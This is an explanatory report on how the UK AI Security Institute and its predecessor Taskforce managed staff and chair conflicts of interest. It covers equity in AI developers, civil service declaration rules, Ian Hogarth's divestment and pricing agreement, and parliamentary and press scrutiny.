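# How the UK AI Safety Institute handled staff with shares in, or past jobs at, AI developers

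## The Institute, the kinds of equity, and the rules that applied

The AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the Institute") is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. It focuses mostly on frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The Institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and took the name AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out three functions: evaluating models, doing research on AI safety, and passing information between developers, governments and the public. The Institute tests whether a model would help someone build a weapon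 or attack a computer network, how easily users can get round its safeguards, what harm it might do to society, and whether it could escape human control. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and takes no responsibility for developers' decisions to release them.

DSIT was the Institute's parent department until 2026. In July of that year the government announced that it would share out DSIT's functions and move the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which oversees the civil service (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move seems to have happened, since the Cabinet Office issued a notice about the Institute's leadership that September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), but the Institute's website still lists DSIT as its parent. Under both departments, developers have shared their models voluntarily.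 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the Institute has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the Institute briefly lost access to some models. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Access returned after 17 days, following lobbying by the UK's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). At the end of November the Prime Minister was still "offering" companies the Institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

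The Institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them whatever its staff own. Its staff may also have personal interests in those companies. The Institute recruits from the developers whose models it tests, because few people elsewhere have worked on such systems. Its website advertises more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who leave these companies often keep equity in them, which here means any ownership stake or right to one, such as shares, options, stock units or profit-sharing units. In 2023 DSIT argued that a government testing body was needed partly because most evaluations took place inside the large technology companies, where no outsider could verify the results. It wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". A tester's equity in a developer puts that independence in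 doubt, even if the tester works honestly.

### How a financial interest could bear on a test

The Cabinet Office's guidance for departments, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, takes its definition of a conflict of interest from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Under that definition, a conflict exists wherever circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest could impair or influence someone's judgement in an official role. The person does not have to benefit, and the perception of undue influence can be enough. The definition covers at least four kinds of decision at the Institute. The examples below are inferred from the nature of the work and describe no known incident.

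Testers have limited time with an unreleased model, so they must choose whether to spend it on biology or hacking, and how hard to push at the safeguards. A former employee of the developer may know where the model is weak. That knowledge is an excellent reason to hire them, but they could also use it to steer tests away from the weaknesses. An outsider would find it very hard to tell a biased choice of tests from an ordinary scientific judgement. Equity also creates a conflict of interest in tests of competitors' models, because someone with shares in Anthropic gains if OpenAI's model does badly.

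Testers also have to decide how serious a finding is. The Institute doesn't pass or fail models, so a finding's effect depends largely on its wording. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to get past a model's safeguards. One tester might report a serious weakness, while another might report that the safeguards hold up well against anyone but a determined expert, and both descriptions would be defensible. With this much latitude, a small financial interest can influence a tester's judgment, often without the tester noticing.

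The timing of a warning matters because one that arrives before launch can delay a product, while the same warning a month later costs the developer much less. A private company's launch may also fall close to a funding round, which sets the price of the staff's shares.

Testers also learn what unreleased models can do, and DSIT imagined the Institute as a "trusted intermediary" between firms that cannot talk freely because of competition law and worries about intellectual property. A tester who owns listed shares could trade on such knowledge, which would risk the crime of insider dealing. A tester who owns private shares has fewer chances to trade but could still use the knowledge to decide whether to sell at the next opportunity. A tester with no shares who used to work at a developer could let a rival's result slip to friends there.

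A current holding is the easiest interest to deal with, at least in principle, because it has a price and its owner can get rid of it. A past job can't be undone, and it leaves friendships and loyalties, sometimes grudges, and often a shared view of which risks deserve attention. An employer can keep the person away from the old company's models for a while and wait for its influence to fade. The hope of a future job is harder still to deal with, since it may be no more than a thought, and developers pay far better than the civil service. The government deals with it mainly when people leave, through the Business Appointment Rules on jobs after government, which the Cabinet Office explains in *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. One recruit can have shares, old colleagues and a team that would gladly take them back, and selling the shares removes only the first of these interests.

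### The equity a recruit may bring

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shares trade on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its staff commonly receive part of their pay as stock units that "vest", or turn into ordinary shares, in instalments over several years. Leavers normally forfeit unvested units and keep the shares that have vested. They can sell those shares in minutes at a public price, provided they hold no inside information. Divestment, meaning selling or otherwise giving up a holding, therefore costs a DeepMind recruit some tax and any later rise in the share price. The holding is also less of a concern because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and one bad test of one model would probably not move its share price much.

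Equity in a company whose whole value rests on its AI models is different, and it is also much harder to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private from 2023 to 2025, when the Institute built up its staff. Their shares did not trade on an exchange, and holders could not simply find a buyer, because private companies usually reserve the right to approve any transfer. Staff in such companies wait for a tender offer, in which the company buys shares from employees at a set price or invites investors to do so. The company decides when this happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Anthropic's first buyback for staff, in 2025, was open only to people with at least two years' service and capped how much each could sell. If the government had told a former employee to sell all their shares, they might not have been able to.

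A recruit from Anthropic might hold options instead of shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the option is granted. The holder must pay that price to get a share they could sell, and may owe tax on a paper gain before receiving any cash. Many American start-ups also cancel unused options a few months after an employee leaves. So around the time they join the government, a recruit may have to choose between spending a large sum on shares they may not be allowed to sell and losing the options.

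OpenAI's staff long held a more unusual kind of equity called profit participation units, which gave them a claim on a share of the future profits of a business that a nonprofit controlled. The units carried no vote, and in practice holders could sell them only when OpenAI arranged a sale. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents also let it cancel the vested units of people who refused to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never used this term, and dropped it. While the term was in force, former employees with units had to consider that publishing criticism of OpenAI might lead it to cancel their units, as well as reduce the units' value. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and replaced the units with ordinary stock, so whether a recruit brought units or stock to the Institute depends on when they left OpenAI.

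Selling early can mean giving up a lot of money. OpenAI's staff sale in early 2024 valued the company at about $86 billion, and the one in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion. Each unit gained less than those figures suggest, because the company issued new equity in between, but someone who sold at the first date to take a government job still gave up several times what they received. A person who cannot sell, or will not at that price, can surrender the equity for nothing or try to give it to charity (which also tends to need the company's consent). Otherwise they keep it and stay out of the relevant work. A stock-market listing would remove most of these obstacles, though usually only after a lock-up of some months, when insiders may not sell.

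A recruit who sells all their shares in an AI developer may still own part of it through another company. Alphabet and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a recruit who sells Anthropic shares but keeps Alphabet ones still has a small indirect stake in Anthropic. Anyone with a pension in a global index fund has an even smaller stake in nearly everything. No sensible rule would cover holdings that remote, but any rule needs a cut-off, and the general texts do not set one in pounds or percentages.

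### What the rules require of civil servants

The rules depend on the kind of post. The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) describes the government's separate rules for ministers, special advisers, non-executive directors and senior civil servants. The relevant groups at the Institute are civil servants, direct ministerial appointees, secondees and contractors.

The Institute is part of a government department, so people on its own payroll, including those on fixed-term contracts, are ordinarily civil servants. The Civil Service Code, which is based on a 2010 Act, requires them to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and forbids them to use their position, or information they get through it, for private gain. That code sets out general principles in a page or two, and the detailed rules on shares are in the *Civil Service management code*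 (2013), which departments must follow when they set terms of employment. The government's page for the management code lists its most recent change as an update to the summary text in January 2026.

That code lets civil servants invest freely in shares unless the nature of their work calls for limits. They must take no part in any decision that could affect the value of their own investments, and they must not use what they learn at work to advance their finances. They must also declare any shares or other securities that they could use their position to benefit, including any they know a spouse, partner or child holds. They must then obey the department's instructions on keeping, disposing of or managing the holding.

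A civil servant can therefore be required to sell shares. No rule says that a tester must sell shares in a frontier developer, but the department may instruct one to do so, and refusing would breach the terms of employment. The code does not say how to comply when the equity is private and the company has no sale planned. In practice, the person would have to recuse themselves, taking no part in decisions relating to the holding, until a sale is possible.

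The Cabinet Office guidance, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, sets out a procedure for these duties. The current version dates from November 2024, more than a year after the Taskforce made its first hires, so the rules for those hires may have differed. Before the department offers a job, the successful candidate must declare any holdings, jobs and ties that could bias their official work or seem to. They must add new interests as they arise, and the department reviews their interests again when they change roles. Under the guidance, most declarations should not prevent someone from being hired.

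Several entries on the list of interests to declare are closely relevant to the Institute. One covers shares in a business in which the person's team, directorate or, if appropriate, department has an interest. For a team that tests models, that clearly includes the companies that make them. The list doesn't name options or profit-sharing units, but its entries for financial interests and "any other relevant interests" are broad enough to include them. Previous jobs have their own entry, with particular weight on a person's first years in the civil service. The guidance also covers more of an official's private life than the management code does. It includes the interests of parents, siblings and close friends, to the extent that the official can reasonably know what they own, which could mean many people for someone in San Francisco or London AI circles.

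Usually the line manager decides what to do. The manager first asks whether the interest is relevant, and then puts it in one of three classes:

- an actual conflict, where an existing interest creates a risk that it impairs or influences the official's judgement;
- a potential conflict, where an interest could do so in future;
- a perceived conflict, where a reasonable person could think that it does.

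The department must remove an actual conflict entirely by changing the person's duties, recusing them, having them divest or ending one of their roles. It may let a potential or perceived conflict continue if it finds effective ways to reduce it, which the government calls "mitigations", such as closer monitoring or telling colleagues about the interest.

Under the plain wording of the guidance, a tester who holds Anthropic equity and works on an Anthropic model has an actual conflict, because the work could affect the value of something they already own. The Institute would have to take the tester off the work or have them sell the equity. A past job at Anthropic with no remaining equity looks more like a perceived conflict, which the Institute could manage. Thoughts of returning there look like a potential conflict. This is a reading of the guidance, not a ruling, and a manager could reasonably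 treat a small Alphabet holding as a less serious kind of conflict.

Recusal works less well at the Institute, which deals with a handful of firms, than in a department that deals with thousands. Keeping one researcher away from OpenAI's models might remove a third of the testing that the researcher was hired to do. If a stake in one developer also counts as a conflict when testing its rivals' models, as it arguably should, recusal might remove nearly all of it. Recusal is therefore a heavy burden on the Institute and a light one on the recruit, while the reverse is true of divestment. Under the guidance, the department chooses between them.

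The Cabinet Office advises the line manager to have a second colleague check the proposed decision, and to consider how it would sound if explained to a judge or the public. It also allows for an independent decision-maker in some cases, which would be useful where the manager and recruit came from the same company. Disputes go up the line to the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior official, who may take advice from the Cabinet Office, but the department's decision is final. DSIT could therefore get advice from outside the department. The Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so that advice would come from its own department.

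After the first declaration, central checks apply mostly to the Senior Civil Service, the top grades. Senior civil servants must confirm every year that their declarations are up to date, even if they have nothing to declare, and the department's audit and risk committee should scrutinise the results. Researchers below those grades must report changes, but the central guidance does not require them to confirm their declarations every year. The National Audit Office sets a higher standard, under which all staff declare every year and attest that the declaration is complete, and the department keeps the answers in a central online register, trains all staff, and counts how many comply. A department can choose to adopt that standard.

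Anyone who fails to declare a relevant interest risks disciplinary action. Outsiders would rarely learn of the interest, whether or not it was declared. Departments have to publish only the relevant interests of board members and the paid outside jobs of senior civil servants, so a tester's shareholdings are not made public.

### Appointees, secondees and contractors

A direct ministerial appointee is appointed by a minister to a short-term or advisory role and is not a civil servant. The government's latest guidance on such posts, *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments June 2026* (2026), distinguishes them from special advisers, who are temporary civil servants with a political role, and from public appointments, such as the chair of a public body's board. Although Ian Hogarth, the Institute's first chair, had a title that suggested a public appointment, he was a direct ministerial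 appointee. So the management code, under which civil servants can be ordered to dispose of shares, did not apply to him.

The government's policy paper *Direct appointments* (2022) requires direct appointees to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, a short statement of ethical standards for anyone in public office, and the *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019). The code was written for non-executive board members, and the government expects it to form part of their terms of appointment. According to DSIT (2024), appointees must declare any private interest, financial or not, that may conflict with their public duties or may seem to. Close family members' interests count too. Appointees make the declaration to the senior civil servant who sponsors their work, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers*, a page on a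 website that republishes parliamentary records.

A duty to declare shares does not include a duty to sell them. For a direct ministerial appointee, divestment becomes binding when the department makes it a condition and the appointee accepts. At senior level the Permanent Secretary agrees the mitigations, as happened when the first chair undertook to sell his AI shares. Much therefore depends on negotiation. A minister who badly wants a particular person has less bargaining power than a manager filling one of a hundred research posts, although the chair's post draws far more attention from Parliament and the press, which strengthens the minister's position.

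Secondees work for the Institute while another organisation still employs them. If that organisation is a frontier developer, the secondee depends for salary and promotion on a company whose models the Institute tests, and selling shares would not change that. The Cabinet Office requires the same declaration before a secondment begins as before a job offer, and expects the department to explore possible conflicts before it agrees to the posting. The department can then refuse the secondee or restrict what they work on. Once the posting starts, the department's power over the secondee comes mostly from the secondment agreement, so the terms of that agreement determine whether they must sell any holdings.

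Contractors have the least central guidance. The Cabinet Office wrote its rules on outside interests for civil servants at all grades, permanent or fixed-term, and a self-employed specialist whom the Institute hires for a few months of testing is not a civil servant. Separate procurement guidance covers conflicts among the officials who award contracts, but not a contractor who owns shares in the company under test. The contract therefore has to specify what the contractor must declare, who judges it, and whether they must sell their shares.

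## The chair's agreement to sell his AI shares, from June 2023

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's first chair, came from venture capital. According to *Ian Hogarth*, a profile by the start-up conference Slush, he co-founded the concert-listings company Songkick, then became a prolific "angel" investor, putting his own money into very young companies, before joining the investment fund Plural. Since 2018 he had also co-written *State of AI*, an annual report on progress in the field. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, described him in June 2023 as the author of a Financial Times essay that called for slowing the race to "God-like" AI. The post also relayed his appeal for AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, since he had £100 million to spend and a global summit to prepare.

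### The announcement

The government announced Ian Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It cited his commercial experience and connections across the AI sector as reasons to appoint him. He would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and have delegated authority to make decisions quickly, as the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic. AI companies had already promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth would therefore have a say over public money and the testing of companies in his portfolio.

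The government covered Hogarth's possible conflicts of interest in the notes to editors at the end of the press release. He and DSIT were both responsible for identifying and addressing any interest that might conflict with his duties, or appear to. He had agreed to a series of measures to limit conflicts, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) or safety tools for them. There would also be "regular checks and controls" as the Taskforce's work changed.

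The UK government named no companies and set no public deadline. It said that mitigations were "being put in place" with effect from the start of the role, which suggests that some were unfinished when he began. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that he sold his Anthropic stake after he joined, so he owned shares in a frontier developer for an unknown period while chairing the Taskforce. A delay is not surprising, since private shares can take months to sell, but the terms that applied until he sold matter as much as the promise to sell.

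### What he had to sell

The fullest public account of the agreement is *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, an entry in the register of interests of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT published the entry in October 2024 and updated it in February 2025 to reflect Hogarth's reappointment.

Hogarth and DSIT's Permanent Secretary agreed that he would not hold investments directly related to the work of the Taskforce, or later of the Institute. On its face, that ruled out new purchases as well as old holdings. The department judged that four of his investments fell directly within scope:

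- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models;
- Stability AI, a London company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion;
- Conjecture, a London start-up that works on keeping AI systems under control;
- Lakera, a Swiss company that sells software to protect language models from malicious instructions.

Anthropic and Stability AI build foundation models, while Conjecture and Lakera seem to match the promise about safety tools. It was sensible to include both kinds of company, because their shares could bias a chair in opposite directions. News that a model's safeguards were weak could hurt Anthropic but might bring customers to Lakera, so a chair who kept shares only in safety companies could have gained from alarming results.

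According to DSIT, Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his investment in Faculty, a London AI consultancy with many government clients, although the department had judged it out of scope. DSIT gives no reason for the Faculty sale. One plausible reason is that Faculty might bid for Taskforce contracts, and he would have had to recuse himself each time.

DSIT records no sale of Hogarth's shares in Stability AI. Instead, he "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them. The department does not explain why he kept the shares or how the arrangements work. He may have found no buyer. The terms of the arrangements determine whether he still had a financial interest in the company. If he gave up everything the shares might ever bring in, for example by pledging the proceeds to charity, he had no financial reason to care how the company did.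 If he gave up only the rise in value after June 2023, he could still get back what the shares had been worth at that date. He would then lose money if the company failed, which would give him a reason to protect it. Failure was a real risk, as Stability AI's chief executive resigned in March 2024 amid reports that the company was short of money.

### The pricing rule

Any rise in Anthropic's value between Hogarth's appointment and the sale could have earned him a higher price for his shares, and his decisions as chair might have contributed to that rise. The agreement prevented this gain by fixing the price at its level in June 2023, when he became chair. DSIT says this was done so that he would receive no economic benefit from later events.

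An invented example shows how much money such a rule can involve. DSIT has not published the size of Hogarth's stake, and the example is not an estimate of it. Suppose an investor became chair in June 2023 with $100,000 of Anthropic shares. The New York Times puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and press reports of a funding round that May gave a similar figure, so the invented stake is 0.0025% of the company. A round in early 2024 reportedly valued Anthropic at about $18 billion. By May 2026, according to the newspaper, it could soon be worth $900 billion. In November 2026 the company priced its stock-market listing at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

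| Date | Value of Anthropic | Value of the invented stake, before dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | About $4 billion | $100,000 |
| Early 2024 | About $18 billion | $450,000 |
| May 2026 | $900 billion "soon" | $22.5 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $37.5 million |

The later figures overstate the value of any real holder's stake because they ignore dilution from the new shares Anthropic issued. If dilution had halved the investor's percentage by November 2026, the stake would have been worth about $19 million at the listing price.

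Suppose the investor found a buyer in early 2024. They would have received up to $450,000 without the rule and $100,000 under it, so the rule removed a gain of up to $350,000. If they had sold within a few weeks of taking the job, before the price moved, the rule would have removed nothing. The investor also missed the $37 million that the shares would have gained after early 2024, but that was because they had sold the shares, not because of the rule.

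Hogarth's sacrifice was probably mostly of this second kind. He told The New York Times that selling had been an "expensive" choice but the right one, adding, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all." The newspaper describes him as an early backer of Anthropic. He could keep any profit he had made on the shares before June 2023, which seems fair, since his work as chair could not have produced it.

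The rule works less well if the price falls. A chair can give up a gain by selling below the market price, but no ordinary buyer will pay more than that to spare the chair a loss. Until the sale was agreed, Hogarth could therefore have lost money if Anthropic had done badly. The fixed price removed his reason to push the value up, but he still had some reason to keep it from falling. This risk was small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but probably larger for a start-up such as Conjecture.

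DSIT also does not explain how the June 2023 price was worked out, either for Anthropic or for the smaller companies. Private companies have no daily share price, and the price from the last funding round is only a guide, because new investors often get better terms than earlier shareholders. Anthropic had raised money only a month before Hogarth's appointment, so there was a recent price to use. The smaller companies would have been harder to value.

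When shares are sold for less than they are worth, the buyer gains what the seller gives up. If the invented investor sells shares worth $450,000 for $100,000, the buyer gains $350,000. DSIT has not named Hogarth's buyers or said what kind of buyers they were. They may have been other shareholders, or the companies themselves, since private companies often have the right to buy shares before an outsider can. If he had sold to a relative or business partner at an old price, the gain would have gone to someone close to him. Nothing in the public record suggests that this happened, but a statement that the buyers were unconnected with him would have ruled it out without revealing how much he owned.

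If Hogarth's Anthropic shares carried the usual limits on transfer, he needed the company's consent to sell them. The chair of the body that was going to test Anthropic's models would then have depended on Anthropic to meet his own terms of appointment. This is an inference from how private shares usually work, and it would apply to most recruits with such equity. A department could reduce the problem by having an official, instead of the appointee, ask the company for consent.

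### Contracts, information and the investment firm

The agreement also required Hogarth to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving any company in which he had a financial interest. This rule covered both the holdings he was allowed to keep and those he was waiting to sell, so it was a useful safeguard in addition to the sales.

However, the Institute's most sensitive decisions are mostly not about procurement. The recusal DSIT describes does not cover choosing which models to test, wording a finding, or deciding when to warn a developer. For in-scope companies, the department relied on the sale to remove the conflict, and on the pricing rule until then. A broader recusal for those months would have covered these decisions, but a chair who could take no part in decisions about Anthropic would have been of limited use in 2023, when the Taskforce was negotiating with a handful of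 developers. Hogarth and the department may have had an understanding about a broader recusal that DSIT left out, since its entry sets out only the "principal requirements".

A separate term barred him from sharing non-public information with outside interests. A chair might learn that a developer's next model was much better than its rivals expected, or had a serious flaw, and either fact would be worth money to an investment fund. A chair who told colleagues nothing might still judge a start-up differently after seeing an unreleased model. Outsiders would also find a breach very hard to detect.

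Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, one of the people who run the fund, and DSIT expected him to continue his normal business while he was chair. A general partner usually also takes a share of the profits on successful investments. He agreed to recuse himself from Plural's decisions to buy or sell investments in companies directly within the Institute's scope. This prevented him from using what he learned in government to choose Plural's investments in AI companies that DSIT counted as in scope.

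The recusal, as published, covers decisions to invest and to sell, so he could still do other work for the fund, such as advising companies that Plural already partly owns or raising money from the fund's investors. It also does not clearly remove his share of the profit if his partners buy into an in-scope company without him. DSIT extends the recusal to "any direct economic interest in such companies" but, in the same sentence, makes an exception where he is "a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle".

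A collective investment vehicle is a fund that pools money from many people. A passive investor has no say in what the fund buys, and a minority investor owns less than half of it. Any such rule needs an exception for remote holdings such as pensions, but this one is wider. It seems to cover an investment in someone else's venture fund, even one with much of its money in a single AI developer. DSIT has set no limit on his share of the fund or on how much of the fund's money could be in one company. The exception probably does not cover his main stake in Plural, because he helps to run the firm and so is hardly a passive investor there.

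### Deciding what was in scope

Nearly all these terms depended on whether the department judged a company to be "in scope". If it did, Hogarth had to sell his shares or give up any gain from them, and stay out of Plural's decisions about the company. Otherwise, he could keep the shares but had to recuse himself from any procurement decision that involved the company. DSIT says that he declared "a number of" other financial interests to the Permanent Secretary, who imposed no mitigations on them. It does not name those companies in the list of his financial interests or say how many there were. DSIT judged that the investments of Hogarth's wife, who runs the carbon removal start-up Supercritical, were also out of scope.

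Nobody would expect the chair of an AI testing body to sell shares in a fusion company such as Proxima Fusion, which is developing power plants and is among Hogarth's published directorships. Other cases could reasonably be decided either way. Hogarth was a director of Unitary, in which he had led Plural's investment, and which makes AI that detects harmful content online, according to Slush. The department had a defensible reason to leave Unitary off its list, because the June 2023 promise concerned safety tools for foundation models and Unitary protects websites from what people post. In everyday English, though, its product is an AI safety tool. Hogarth was also a director of Oriole Networks, which is developing optical networks for the data centres that run AI. It builds no models, but it would presumably gain if developers spent more on computing.

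A narrow definition is practical because an investor who had to sell everything that might benefit from AI would have had to leave the profession, and few people with Hogarth's knowledge would have accepted the job on those terms. But outsiders can't check where the department drew the line, because they know the four companies on one side and only some of those on the other. They can't tell whether the unnamed companies include a supplier to Anthropic or a customer of OpenAI, or whether none of them has anything to do with AI.

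The scope of the work also changed after June 2023, when the Taskforce was a small team with a budget and a summit to prepare for. By 2025 the Institute was studying cyber attacks, the influence of AI on people's opinions, and ways to make society more resilient, so a company that was irrelevant to the chair's work at the start could have become relevant later. The UK government promised "regular checks and controls", which were meant for this situation and would have strengthened the agreement. DSIT has published no account of any check, and its 2025 entry does not mention a holding that moved from one category to the other. The checks may have taken place and found no problem, or the department may have drawn up its list in 2023 and never changed it.

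By February 2025 Hogarth had sold three of the four in-scope holdings, but the register entry also omits the date of each sale and the value of each stake. Without the dates, nobody outside government can say how long he owned part of Anthropic while leading the body that would test its models. The values matter less for judging the pricing rule, which works the same way for a stake of any size, than for judging how strong his conflict of interest was before he sold.

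### When his term ended

DSIT lists three consecutive appointments for Hogarth, the first beginning on 12 June 2023 and the last running from 10 February to 9 December 2025. In a written answer to Parliament on 18 December 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Murray (2025), a minister at the department, listed Hogarth among the appointees whose terms had ended and gave the same dates and a commitment of 10 days a year. At that rate the chair could not have been closely involved in individual tests during 2025, and he had most of the year free for his work as an investor.

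In 2026, however, other sources still described him as chair. The New York Times interviewed him for its profile in May and called him "now chair of the institute". In June the AI Security Institute still had "Our Chair Ian Hogarth" on its website. He probably still had some role there, since he spoke to the newspaper about the Institute and his decision to sell. The job title alone is weaker evidence, because a web page can be out of date and a reporter may copy a title from one. The government may have reappointed him after the minister's answer, or he may have carried on without a formal term, but no published appointment shows which.

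It is just as unclear who chairs the Institute now. The Cabinet Office announced in September 2026 that Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, would become vice-chair, but did not say who the chair was. At the end of November the Institute's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister in their own names (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chairs a separate body, the "AI Taskforce", which the Prime Minister set up in July 2026 to improve public services and economic growth (Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*).

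This uncertainty affects the agreement because it was a condition of Hogarth's appointment. If he stayed on after 9 December 2025 without a new appointment, it is unclear whether he still had to stay out of Plural's decisions on AI companies, and whether he could buy shares in those companies again. The published terms set no waiting period after he leaves. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026, so a former chair could now buy them as easily as anyone else.

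## Parliament and the press ask for details, September 2023 to May 2024

DSIT did not publish the terms of Hogarth's agreement until October 2024. Before then, most of what the public learned about it came through the Communications and Digital Committee, a cross-party group in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber. In July 2023 the committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The inquiry was mostly about risk, regulation and copyright, and Hogarth's investments were a side issue. A Lords committee can question ministers and officials in public and publish its correspondence with them, but the government can reject its recommendations.

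### Hogarth's evidence

Hogarth appeared at the inquiry's first public hearing on 12 September 2023, three months after his appointment. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he had hired ten people with expertise in frontier AI and wanted many more. He was trying to recruit researchers from universities and frontier developers, although the private sector was offering them ten times as much to stay. He wanted the government to be able to test models itself instead of relying on companies "marking their own homework".

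Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, thanked Hogarth for coming out of industry to take a public role, called some conflict of interest inevitable, and asked how the government was managing his. She was particularly interested in "the business that is still investing" in start-ups, presumably his firm, Plural.

Hogarth replied that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, had gone through every investment he had made. He said they had worked out which ones fell within the Taskforce's scope and agreed mitigations "such as divestments". He called this "reasonably expensive" and saw "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares. He named no company, gave no date for any sale, and did not answer the part of the question about Plural. The public did not learn that he had to stay out of some of Plural's decisions until DSIT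 published its register entry 13 months later.

Stowell told Hogarth that publishing the arrangements would protect him as much as anybody else, and that she might write to the Secretary of State to suggest it. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but wanted to wait "until it is all done" because, he said, the companies were commercial organisations and were still handling the divestments. His remark suggests that he needed the companies' cooperation to sell his shares, and it shows that some of the work was unfinished three months into the job.

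Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, was one of the three other witnesses that afternoon. Stability AI is the only in-scope company for which DSIT records no sale of Hogarth's shares. The committee asked Hogarth and Brooks about open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and closed models, which developers control. Stability AI, which released open models, and Anthropic, which sold access to closed ones, both had a commercial interest in the answer.

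Hogarth, the chair, spoke at the hearing on a policy question that could affect companies he had invested in, and the recusals in his agreement did not cover policy advice. But nothing he said looks like an attempt to promote a holding. He listed problems with both open and closed models. He praised some of Stability AI's work, but also told the committee that companies released open models for business reasons and that criminals had adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. The last point was awkward for Stability AI, whose own image generator accounted for about 80% of AI-generated images by some estimates, according to Brooks.

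### The Permanent Secretary's reply

Ten days later Stowell wrote to Munby rather than to the Secretary of State. In her *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023), which the committee published the same day, she asked for more information about what the department had done to address Hogarth's potential conflicts.

Munby (2023) replied on 19 October. She had carried out a "full review" of his interests, and the two had signed a joint statement of the agreed measures. She declined to publish the statement because it was "commercially sensitive", but offered a summary and a meeting.

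Much of the summary repeated the June 2023 press release, including its promise of regular checks and controls. Munby added that the review had covered indirect as well as direct holdings, and that the mitigation for each depended on the nature of the business and of the holding. She also wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" those mitigations, which means some were still incomplete four months after he became chair. She did not say which ones, or what Hogarth had to stay out of in the meantime.

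Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason for secrecy while a sale is under way. A buyer who knows the seller has promised the government to sell has little reason to offer a good price, and private companies often prefer to keep their share prices confidential. But commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason to withhold the terms unrelated to a sale. Munby could have told the committee publicly which decisions Hogarth had to stay out of, as DSIT did a year later.

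Munby also wrote that the Taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of DSIT, and that the standard Business Appointment Rules would apply when anyone's term ended. As worded, this includes Hogarth, even though he was a direct ministerial appointee rather than a civil servant. His register entry sets no conditions for the period after he leaves, and the rules partly fill that gap. However, they concern jobs, so they would not by themselves stop a former chair from buying shares in an AI company.

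The committee published Munby's letter on 26 October, according to the inquiry's document list in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which the Taskforce had helped to prepare, opened six days later.

### The Citizens' investigation

While the Lords were asking about Hogarth, The Citizens, a non-profit campaigning group that does journalism on democracy and data, examined the backgrounds of four other people connected with the Taskforce. Byline Times published the findings on 30 October 2023 in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The group worked largely from public material such as grant announcements, company blogs and press reports, and put some questions to DSIT.

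Many of the ties it listed were through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of the movement's funders prioritise the risk of an AI catastrophe. The largest of these was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

| Person | Financial ties listed | Other associations listed |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit | Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, invested in Entrepreneur First, the company he co-founded, in 2017 and 2022 | Had praised Hassabis publicly; chaired ARIA, a government research funder |
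| Yoshua Bengio, advisory board | Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the research institute he founded; he was among the key employees who shared $10 million when ServiceNow bought his company Element AI | Advised ServiceNow, a software supplier to the UK government, on research |
| Paul Christiano, advisory board | Had worked for OpenAI until 2021; The Citizens could not establish whether he kept any financial interest | Advised Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 |
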